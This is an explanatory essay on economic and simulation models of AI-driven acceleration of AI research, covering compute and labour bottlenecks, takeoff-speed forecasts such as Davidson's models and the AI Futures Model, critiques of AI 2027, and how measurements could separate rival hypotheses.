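Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in their METR note that the least certain relationship is how much an increase in capability would speed up algorithmic progress. In the paper's rough calibration, the product of the three factors is currently below one but rising.

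### Labour and experiment compute

How strongly research effort responds to AI capability can change. More capable AI supplies more research labour, but progress could become limited by human judgement, chips for experiments, chips for running the AI researchers, or good training data. Most of the debate has been about whether experiments will be the bottleneck, which depends on how labour and experiment compute combine to produce progress.

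In the Cobb-Douglas form, named after the two men who introduced it in economics, each input has a fixed exponent. Let E be experiment compute and L cognitive labour, both human and artificial, and suppose that

R = E^0.1 · L^0.9

Doubling labour always multiplies research effort by 2^0.9, about 1.87, however much labour there already is. Extra labour never stops helping.

The more general form has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs would change the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. A value above one means that the inputs are good substitutes, a value below one means that they are complements, and σ = 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case. With σ = 0.5 and the same weights, the formula is

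R = 1 / (0.1/E + 0.9/L)

With E fixed at 1, the term 0.1/E never shrinks, so research effort can never exceed 10.

| Cognitive labour, starting from 1 | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | Research effort, complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 |

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour grows in proportion to A. Taking λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 gives r = 1.5. In the Cobb-Douglas case, successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency then take 12, 10.6, 9.4, 8.3, 7.4 and 6.5 months. With complements, they take 12, 11.1, 11.0, 11.8, 13.8 and 17.4 months. The second series shows temporary acceleration, but its first two doublings take only half a month longer in total than those in the Cobb-Douglas case.

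*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the general conditions. If the inputs are good substitutes, acceleration sustains itself when r > 1, just as it does without a bottleneck. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r times the exponent on labour must exceed one. Here the product is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, but if compute had an exponent above one third, r = 1.5 would not be enough.

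With complements, no value of r can keep the growth rate rising indefinitely, because research effort approaches a ceiling. Once effort stops growing, the growth rate can keep rising only if ideas get easier to find. But if they did, a fixed team of humans could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A larger r does delay the slowdown. In the example, growth peaks when efficiency has risen 4.5-fold if r is 1.5, and 18-fold if r is 3.

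The height of the ceiling matters as much as its existence. A lab that multiplied its research effort by ten would still change a great deal before it slowed down. In this example, lowering the weight on compute from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the ceiling to a hundred times the starting effort. Showing that σ is below one therefore rules out endless acceleration from software alone, but not a large temporary burst.

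Reasonable arguments support values of σ both above and below 1. A larger or smarter workforce can save compute by designing experiments more carefully, discarding weak ideas before testing them and learning more from small trials. But it eventually has to test the promising ideas, because reasoning alone cannot replace experimental results.

The result also depends on how the compute input is defined. Whitfill and Wu consider the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current training run, in which case the input is research compute divided by the compute of such a run. If both grow tenfold, a lab can run no more experiments than before. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they make the experiments and the frontier run cheaper by the same proportion. When Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from company data, they found that compute and labor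 were substitutes if the input was research compute, but complements if it was the number of near-frontier experiments.

In this version, better extrapolation from small runs is the one way around the hardware limit on experiments. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of the frontier run, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant factor doesn't change the explosion condition. But if AI researchers were better at extrapolating than people, and kept improving, the effective number of experiments would grow on fixed hardware.

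### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can be a bottleneck in the same way, except that AI can take over the scarce work. Economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that in the usual equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

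*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the output that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An AI that does the same task better with the same compute therefore counts as more efficient, though most people don't use the word that way.

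Efficiency gains alone don't sustain acceleration in this model, because AI labour becomes abundant on the automated tasks while progress comes to depend on the tasks left to humans. Capability gains alone don't sustain it either, because each newly automated task needs some of the same fixed supply of compute, which spreads AI labour more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, without which a wider range of skills eventually runs into diminishing returns.

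Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. If people still have to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour on the other half can raise research effort to at most four times what the people could achieve alone. If they have to do a quarter of the tasks, the limit is 16 times, and if they have to do a tenth, it is 100 times. The limit rises because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks, and because those tasks make up a smaller share of the whole.

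Acceleration sustains itself if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough, even if AI never takes over the last task. With r = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, each 1% rise in A has to increase the output of a unit of compute by more than 0.67% and shrink the share of human-only tasks by more than 0.33%. Although the tasks are complements, the human-only ones may not stop the acceleration, as a fixed supply of experiment compute with no replacement eventually would, because AI keeps reducing their share.

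However, Tadepalli's result does not address Whitfill and Wu's argument, because his model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and AI cannot replace these chips as it can replace humans on a task.

### Why an acceleration may end or stay narrow

Even without a shortage of labour or chips, the elasticities may fall as AI uses up the improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than others, and therefore expect growth spurts.

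Suppose that training a model requires two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If total compute is the sum of what each algorithm uses, then 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. If each initially uses half the compute and AI makes one of them nine times as efficient, total compute falls from two units to 1.11, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. The improved algorithm now uses a tenth of the compute, and a further 1% improvement in it raises overall efficiency by about 0.1%, compared with 0.5% at the start. Even if it needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only be double its initial level. The rapid gains therefore end unless AI starts to improve the other algorithm too.

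A natural ceiling has the same effect. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If they run at 50% of their possible efficiency, AI can at most double it, even if the first improvements come quickly. Algorithms have had far more room to improve. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. They expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as when making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which require expensive experiments to test. Extrapolating from the tasks where AI first proves useful can therefore easily overestimate a spurt.

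A lasting acceleration can also be narrow, since the core loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. The broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy accelerate only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to them.

For example, suppose the total elasticity for algorithmic efficiency is 1.1, so that its growth rate rises by about 7% with each doubling. If each doubling also reduces the carry-over to broad capability by 13%, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7% per doubling, even though algorithmic efficiency is accelerating. The economists capture this by adding the elasticity of the carry-over itself, which they call a superelasticity. Here it is −0.2, which lowers the total to 0.9, and growth in broad capability slows because the total is below one.

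This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms cannot provide, whereas computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But the separation may not last, because a narrow system optimising for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Gains that need larger computers

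So far, an improvement in algorithms has had the same proportional effect at any training scale, so capability depends only on A × T. This assumption conflicts with the finding by Gundlach and co-authors that past improvements have helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) · T

where min means the smaller of the two values. Let training compute be 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the computers are too small to benefit. A tenfold increase in training compute would then raise capability a hundredfold.

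As long as T is larger than A, the equation gives the same capability as A · T. Data on frontier models from years when compute was growing fast could therefore fit both equations perfectly. To tell the equations apart, researchers have to train both small and large models with the new algorithms.

The economists also reply to the view that better algorithms depend on larger computers. They argue that companies have been building larger computers every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well only at small scale. If compute stopped growing, or if someone told an AI to improve itself on fixed hardware, the search would shift toward algorithms that make better use of small runs. Academic labs with little compute already look for such algorithms to some extent. The disagreement is thus partly about whether the bias toward large scale comes from the nature of algorithms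 or from the incentives of the people who found them. Experiments on past algorithms can show that the bias exists, but not which explanation is right.

### Revenue, investment and hardware

Assuming fixed hardware is reasonable over a few months but becomes less realistic over several years. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. These improve later models directly and also make it possible to run more experiments and more AI researchers. Output in this loop can mean world GDP or a single company's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within companies. Much of the spending still comes from investors who expect future revenue, so investment can grow faster than sales, or collapse before sales do.

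The loop could accelerate capability even without better algorithms if each gain led to enough new hardware and data. This growth is not self-sustaining acceleration as defined here, because it relies on an expanding stock of chips. But it could raise the ceiling in the example with complements, since research effort can grow as experiment compute grows. Hardware growth would then determine the pace of progress after the software-only burst fades.

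When two stocks build each other, a single total elasticity is no longer enough. Suppose that 1% more of each stock changes the pace at which both grow by the following invented amounts.

| | From 1% more algorithmic efficiency | From 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of algorithmic progress | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| Pace of adding chips | +0.3% | +0.5% |

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall if algorithms improved alone, since 0.9 is below one, and that of chips alone would fall even sooner, since 0.5 is lower still. But if efficiency rises by 2% and the stock of chips by 1%, the pace of algorithmic progress rises by 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2%, and the pace of adding chips by 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1%. Each increase is 1.1 times the gain in the corresponding stock, so both growth rates go up and the combined system accelerates.

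The multiplier of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, which is the multiplier that every stock shares when the gains are in the right proportion. Growth accelerates in the long run if this number is above one. When there are two stocks and neither can accelerate alone, this happens if the product of the two links between them is larger than the product of the amounts by which they fall short of one. Algorithms fall short by 0.1 and chips by 0.5, which multiply to 0.05. The links multiply to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so growth accelerates. If better algorithms raised the pace of adding chips by only 0.1% instead of 0.3%, the links would multiply to 0.04 and growth would slow.

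Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive this kind of condition for any number of research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in another, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors together produce a singularity within six years. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, which is close to Tadepalli's condition for capability.

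The eigenvalue shows whether growth eventually accelerates, but not how soon. A system with an eigenvalue of 1.1 could stay near its present growth rate for decades if chip factories and power stations take years to build. Ord's point about generation time matters even more here than in software, because a feedback loop that includes factories cannot run faster than people or machines can build them.

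The same calculation applies within software. The previous section assumed that training an AI and running it become more efficient together. Cunningham and colleagues also model the two efficiencies as separate stocks. AI researchers that run more efficiently help improve training, and better-trained models help make AI more efficient to run. This extra loop could start an acceleration even when the core loop is too weak to start one alone, although they interpret early evidence as a sign that the extra loop is weak.

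### What to measure

Each of these structures makes a different quantity decisive.

| Structure | What someone would need to measure |
|---|---|
| Core loop | The returns to research, and the two links from efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort, on one capability scale |
| Labour and experiment compute | How much research effort rises when labour grows many times over and compute does not |
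| Human-only tasks | How fast these tasks shrink as a share of research, and how fast AI output per chip rises |
| Two algorithms or a natural ceiling | Which parts of training AI improves, what share of the cost each represents, and how much room is left |
| Narrow skill | Whether a given gain in efficiency brings smaller and smaller gains in ordinary work |
| Scale-dependent gains | The effect of the same new algorithm in small and large training runs |
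| Economic loop | How revenue responds to capability, and how investment in chips responds to revenue |

We can estimate some of these elasticities from company accounts. If a lab minimises its costs, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If AI researchers account for 10% of the budget, and 1% more capability has the same effect as 2% more AI researchers, then 1% more capability adds about 0.2% to research effort. If a lab spends its money badly, these figures would be misleading, but they would still show what its managers believe.

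Spending shares could also give early warning of a compute bottleneck. In the Cobb-Douglas example, experiment compute stays at 10% of spending however much labour grows. When compute and labour are complements, that share rises from 10% to 53% after labour grows tenfold and to 99% after it grows a thousandfold. A steep rise in the share as AI labour becomes plentiful would be evidence that the ceiling is near, provided nothing else had made experiments more expensive.

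Tadepalli tried to work out which measurement would be most useful. In his simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove only 24%. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by about a factor of ten, so the result is believable. But his model leaves out experiment compute, so his ranking doesn't include it.

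## Simulation models that combine many estimates into a forecast

Nobody knows any of the elasticities in the last section precisely, so a single run of the equations makes a poor forecast. Forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation instead. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and a computer draws one value from each, solves the equations and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the share of runs in which takeoff lasts less than a year is the model's probability of such a takeoff.

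Suppose that takeoff time is the distance AI has to improve divided by the speed at which it improves. If the simulation draws a distance of two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) and a speed of half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff takes four years. The next draw might be six orders of magnitude at 0.4 a year, which gives 15 years. The spread of the results comes entirely from the spread of the inputs, so it reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about the inputs but not how uncertain they should be about the equations.

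### Distance and speed: the compute-centric model of 2023

Davidson built his 2023 model for Open Philanthropy around effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For the largest training run, the model multiplies spending by the computing power that a dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of these three factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The model also assumes a link between effective compute and the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

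The most important input is the effective-compute gap, meaning how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. He acknowledged that his evidence was weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might need two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about two orders of magnitude. The gap could exceed five if the hardest tasks require training on work that lasts months instead of seconds. It could be smaller if companies find it hard to hand over only part of a job, because AI may then not reach the 20% mark until it is already close to 100%.

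Davidson first estimated how fast effective compute would grow if AI did not help increase it. Companies would initially raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, partly by devoting a growing share of the world's AI chips to it. Once they could no longer raise that share, growth would slow to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At an average of 0.5 a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

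The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years, and AI automation, which shortens it to about five. If AI does half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half could raise output to eight times the starting level. This is higher than the fourfold limit in Tadepalli's example because Davidson assumed that tasks substitute for one another a little more easily.

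The Monte Carlo simulation gave a median of about three years, not five, because the inputs are connected. If human-level AI is fairly easy to train, the gap below it cannot be very large, and this alone shortens the median to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work removes another year. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. In many of the fastest simulations, the gap was small and companies crossed it largely by moving more of the world's chips into one training run.

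In 2023, Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, but developments since then have made that forecast outdated. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, reports that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson's model assumed. With newer data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster progress also shortens the takeoff. Davidson later estimated that effective compute had recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year, twice the speed in his simple calculation. At that speed, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about four years even without help from AI.

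GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same general method within a model of the wider economy. With its median inputs, it forecasts human-level AI in 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, neither model's creators claim that it accurately describes progress once AI has fully automated AI research.

### Progress after AI replaces the researchers

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start at that point. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The company gets no more chips. The model's only state variable is the level of AI software, which covers all improvements that don't come from extra compute.

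The equation is Jones's, with research effort in the Cobb-Douglas form. In that case, r times the exponent on labour must exceed one, and they call this product r_cog. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started with a measured value of about 1.4 for image recognition and made five adjustments, which raised the estimate as high as 4 before it came down to 1.2.

The model adds a ceiling on software, which Jones's equation lacks. Each doubling of software lowers r_cog by a fixed amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling, the best software that could ever exist. If r_cog starts at 1.2, it falls to one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. A typical run therefore accelerates only temporarily, even though it initially meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

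They estimate the distance to the ceiling by comparison with the human brain. They guess that training the first AI able to replace the researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a brain uses in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They then allow another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, such as more data, better teaching material and learning rules that biology cannot implement. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they treat as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute per year.

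The remaining major input is the initial speed-up of software progress, for which they use a range from 2 to 32 and a median of 8. The Cobb-Douglas equation alone would give about 15. In that calculation, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 2.8, because making researchers faster doesn't add duplicated work. Five surveyed AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 when asked about the total effect, and 28 when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

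They compare software progress after automation with the recent pace of all AI progress, and they attribute half of that pace to compute. Software must therefore improve at six times its recent pace to produce three years of AI progress in one year.

| Total AI progress at the recent pace | Probability that it fits into one year | Probability that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
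| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, getting from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took about three years. When Davidson and Houlden let AI speed up research gradually before full automation, the probability of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. This version also assumed higher returns and a longer distance to the ceiling, so the gradual speedup doesn't account for the whole increase.

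Working through the equations by hand shows which inputs matter. The table below varies one input at a time across its whole range and holds the others at their medians. With every input at its median, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress.

| Input | Range | Years of progress in the first 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| r_cog | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 to 11 (the ceiling) |
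| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years of progress | 3.4 to 5.2 |

A fourth input, the diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel, makes almost no difference at the median r_cog. It matters more when r_cog is far from one, because it then determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works. This follows from the inputs, since no run has more than 16 years of progress left to make. The conclusion is therefore only as well supported as the guess about the ceiling.

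Critics concentrated on that guess. They objected that a long paper with a simulation would lead casual readers to overestimate the evidence behind it, and that the paper contained no evidence about the limits on the explosion's size. Davidson replied that the model itself is only a few lines long, and that writing it down makes the assumptions easier to check and change. He also disputed that there was no evidence on size. He argued, for example, that returns may already be below one, and that ten years of progress would require efficiency gains very large by the historical standards of machine learning. But he granted that some of the figures for improvements beyond the brain came from asking knowledgeable people to guess. The published version now calls the distance to the ceiling "a massive remaining uncertainty".

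The critics are right about the ceiling, but it matters much more for the 20% figure than for the 60% figure. Ten years of progress can't happen in one year unless at least ten years of progress remain, so the 20% figure depends heavily on the guess about the ceiling. With the other inputs at their medians, the first year brings more than three years of progress wherever the ceiling lies in its range, so the 60% figure depends more on r_cog and the initial speed-up. For the 60% figure, the initial speed-up worries me more than the ceiling, because estimates of it rest mainly on small surveys and on the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes that fixed compute never limits research.

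### The AI 2027 model and its critics

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Two models accompanied it. One forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, and the other forecast how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

Eli Lifland, who worked on both, explains the takeoff model in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The forecasters divided the route to superintelligence into milestones. They estimated how many years the human staff would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. If people would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes 0.6 years. In the simulation, the speed-up rose gradually between milestones, while the number of chips stayed fixed, as in Davidson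 and Houlden's model. Lifland considers the human-only years the weakest part, because it is hard even to know how to ask experts about them.

Most of the public criticism was about the arrival date. The forecasters extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In some runs it grew exponentially, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist writing as titotal, criticizes the second curve.

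If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite, regardless of its starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was only 2035. Such a small effect from such a large change suggests that the forecast depends mostly on the chosen curve.

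titotal also objected that the forecasters had given no good reason for the figure of 10% and had put no uncertainty on it. They had pointed to a recent acceleration in measured time horizons, but this could equally mean a one-off gain or a switch to a faster exponential. They had also argued that a year-long task needs few skills beyond those for a week-long task. titotal doubted this for systems that learn from examples, since the internet has many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

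Kokotajlo and Lifland corrected several mistakes and withdrew one of their arguments for the curve, but they didn't accept the main conclusion. They thought a forecast has to include effects that lack good data so far, because leaving them out is also an assumption. They still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. Another commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, argues that much of the disagreement comes from how closely a model should be required to match past data, and that titotal is too strict in places.

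Lifland has a reasonable argument for some curve of this kind. If AI eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. But this argument does not establish when that would happen, and the forecast date depended on the 10% figure. Lifland says on AXRP that the original figure was crude, and that such forecasts will depend on intuition until people agree on a trend to extrapolate. titotal's objection to the curve therefore seems to me mostly correct, though it does not show that an early date is unlikely.

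The forecasters later found another error, this one in how their timelines model handled feedback. The model assumed that if AI doubled the productivity of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting β = 0 in Jones's equation, as in Bostrom's equation.

### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, published in December 2025, is the AI Futures Model. Unlike the two previous models of software progress, it lets the supply of compute grow. It also separates coding, which covers everything needed to carry out an experiment, from research taste, which is the skill of setting an overall research direction, choosing experiments and learning from their results.

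In the first stage, the model extrapolates AI's time horizon to the point where AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, which the AI Futures Project calls an automated coder. The model extrapolates over effective compute rather than time, so progress slows if investment slows and speeds up if AI helps with research. The second stage lasts until AI also matches the best human researcher's research taste. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates to superintelligence or stalls until AI gets more compute.

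The model represents research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run, separately from coding because compute for experiments is a bottleneck. Lifland recalls on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model, because the company would still be choosing experiments with the same taste and running them on the same chips. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a fivefold improvement in taste yields five times as much useful research from the same chips. Taste must also reach a limit eventually, but Lifland expects the gains from coding to hit a bottleneck sooner.

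Taste alone can sustain acceleration only if it improves fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. The condition is again s · r > 1, where s now measures how much improvements in taste raise research effort as software becomes more efficient. Lifland uses different letters for s and 1/r.

To estimate s, the forecasters asked people at AI companies how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. They then looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability in other fields, and assumed it would move through the range of taste at a similar pace. This second step is a large extrapolation. Lifland says that public research has essentially not studied how quickly AI's taste improves, so the most important number in the model is based on an analogy with other fields.

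With median inputs, the product s · r is about 0.79, and each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes about 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings get faster. More compute and better coding also contribute to progress, so a run can reach superintelligence fairly quickly even if better taste alone would not make successive doublings faster.

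Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% probability that superintelligence arrives less than a year after an automated coder. After considering what the model leaves out, he puts the probability at 30%. For less than three years, the model gives 43% and he estimates 60%. This adjustment is larger because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which take longer to have an effect than better software but could matter within three years. He also notes that a company with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

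Subtracting one median date from another in these distributions can overstate the typical time between the two milestones. Lifland's median date for AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about three years after his median for an automated coder, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails of slow outcomes, which push the later median date back by more than the typical interval.

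The change between versions of the model also shows how much its forecast depends on its structure. With median inputs, the older version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before full automation of coding, including the correction for diminishing returns | 2 years |
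| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Adding experiment compute as an input | 1 year |

The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new data did. Part of the second row came from a bug in how the old model estimated the help from AI systems between today's and a superhuman coder. The new model gives only a 9% probability that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date. The old simulation sampled many inputs, but this could not reveal that an equation left out diminishing returns.

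The same problem probably affects the new takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for arrival dates. He expected disputes about how to model takeoff to matter more over the following year than evidence about particular inputs. The forecasters revised their dates again in 2026, but a later date for automated coding would not alone show whether s · r is above one.

### The inputs that drive each forecast

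The headline figures cover different periods, listed in the table below. A takeoff with a short first period and a long last one would be consistent with Davidson's median but still count as slow for Lifland.

| Model | Period that counts as takeoff | Inputs that matter most for its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric model, 2023 (GATE uses a similar gap) | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | The effective-compute gap, the room to put more of the world's chips into one training run, and how early AI automates research |
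| AI 2027 takeoff model | From a superhuman coder to superintelligence | The years people would need without AI, and the speed-up from AI at each milestone |
| Software model of 2025 | After AI replaces all AI researchers | r_cog and the initial speed-up, plus the distance to the ceiling for the largest gains |
| AI Futures Model | From an automated coder to superintelligence | How fast research taste improves as software does, how fast ideas get harder to find, and how fast compute grows |

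## How a model identifies the observation that would separate two hypotheses

A modeller can usually adjust two rival models until both reproduce the same record of past progress, so a good fit to that record is not evidence for one over the other. The modeller then runs both models forward and looks for a quantity that they predict differently. The difference has to be large compared with the error in measuring that quantity, or nobody will be able to tell which prediction came true.

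The likelihood ratio accounts for both the gap between the predictions and the measurement error. Suppose that measurement errors follow a normal distribution and that the two predictions lie d standard errors apart. If the observation exactly matches one hypothesis's prediction, the ratio in favour of that hypothesis is e^(d²/2). The ratio is 1.6 for a gap of one standard error, 7.4 for two, and 90 for three. Halving the measurement error doubles d, so it can raise the ratio from 1.6, which is nearly worthless as evidence, to 7.4, which is fairly good.

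An observation that both hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of one, however striking it is. For example, the 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 should not change anyone's mind about whether growth is steady or self-accelerating, because proponents of both views fit their equations to that record. An event helps distinguish the hypotheses when the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did when they bet on a mathematics olympiad.

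### A worked example

The measurement errors in this illustrative example are invented. Under one hypothesis, the returns to research, r, are 1.5, so progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the research. Under the other, r is 0.7, and progress would slow. An observer hopes to tell which is right by watching whether the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency changes.

To keep the algebra short, let β = 1, so that λ = r. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate, g = R^r / A. In natural logarithms,

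log g = r · log R − log A

Research effort combines human effort, H, with AI's contribution. A simple form in which R has an elasticity of s to A is R = H^(1−s) · A^s, which gives

log g = r(1−s) · log H + r · s · log A − log A

The past supplies the missing piece. Before AI contributed anything, R was equal to H. Growth was steady, so r · log H must have risen exactly as fast as log A, and each unit of log A came with 1/r units of log H. If human effort keeps growing at that pace, one further unit of log A changes log g by

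(1−s) + r · s − 1 = s(r − 1)

The change is zero when s is zero, because AI then contributes nothing, and when r = 1, the borderline from the earlier derivation. If human effort were held constant, the change would be s · r − 1 instead. Growth can therefore speed up slightly when r is above one even if s · r is far below one, because people are still adding effort, so a slight upward bend in the trend is not enough to show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

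Doubling A raises log A by 0.69. The first two rows of the table apply the formula over one doubling, with a standard error of 0.25 on the change in log g. The last row uses a direct estimate of r from past research, with a standard error of 0.5 in log r, so the estimate would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true value two times out of three.

| Observation | Prediction if r = 1.5 | Prediction if r = 0.7 | Typical likelihood ratio |
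|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log g when s = 1 | +0.35 | −0.21 | 12 |
| Change in log g when s = 0.1 | +0.035 | −0.021 | 1.02 |
| Direct estimate of log r | 0.41 | −0.36 | 3.2 |

Someone who starts with even odds and sees a typical result from a single observation would end up 92% confident in the right hypothesis if it was the first observation, 51% if it was the second and 76% if it was the third. Because results vary, each observation could also favor the wrong hypothesis. This would happen about 13% of the time with the first, 46% with the second and 22% with the third.

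The trend therefore reveals little about r until AI does much of the research. Waiting for more doublings would hardly help. Once A grows faster than before, human effort rises by less for each doubling of A, and the bend flattens out. If s stays at 0.1, growth settles about 6% above the old rate when r is 1.5 and about 3% below it when r is 0.7. Even the full gap between those two rates gives a ratio of only 1.07. (The same flattening makes the 1.02 in the table slightly too high.)

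By contrast, even a rough measurement of r helps, and ratios from independent measurements multiply. Two such measurements would typically give a combined ratio of about 10, close to the ratio from the trend under full automation. But two studies that rely on the same headcounts or benchmark scores share errors, so the second may add very little.

The standard error of 0.25 may be optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues list two published estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, as well as lower ones for pretraining alone. The tenfold estimate implies a growth rate about 1.8 times as high as the 3.5-fold estimate does, a difference of 0.61 in log g, which is slightly larger than the gap between the two hypotheses. A constant bias cancels out if researchers use the same method before and after the doubling. If they change methods, the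 switch could easily look like an acceleration or hide one.

### Which measurement to make first

The value of measuring a parameter depends on how strongly it affects the forecast and how uncertain it is now. Multiplying the two gives a rough first ranking. A parameter with a large effect is not worth measuring again if researchers already know it to within 1%, and neither is a very uncertain one that barely changes the forecast.

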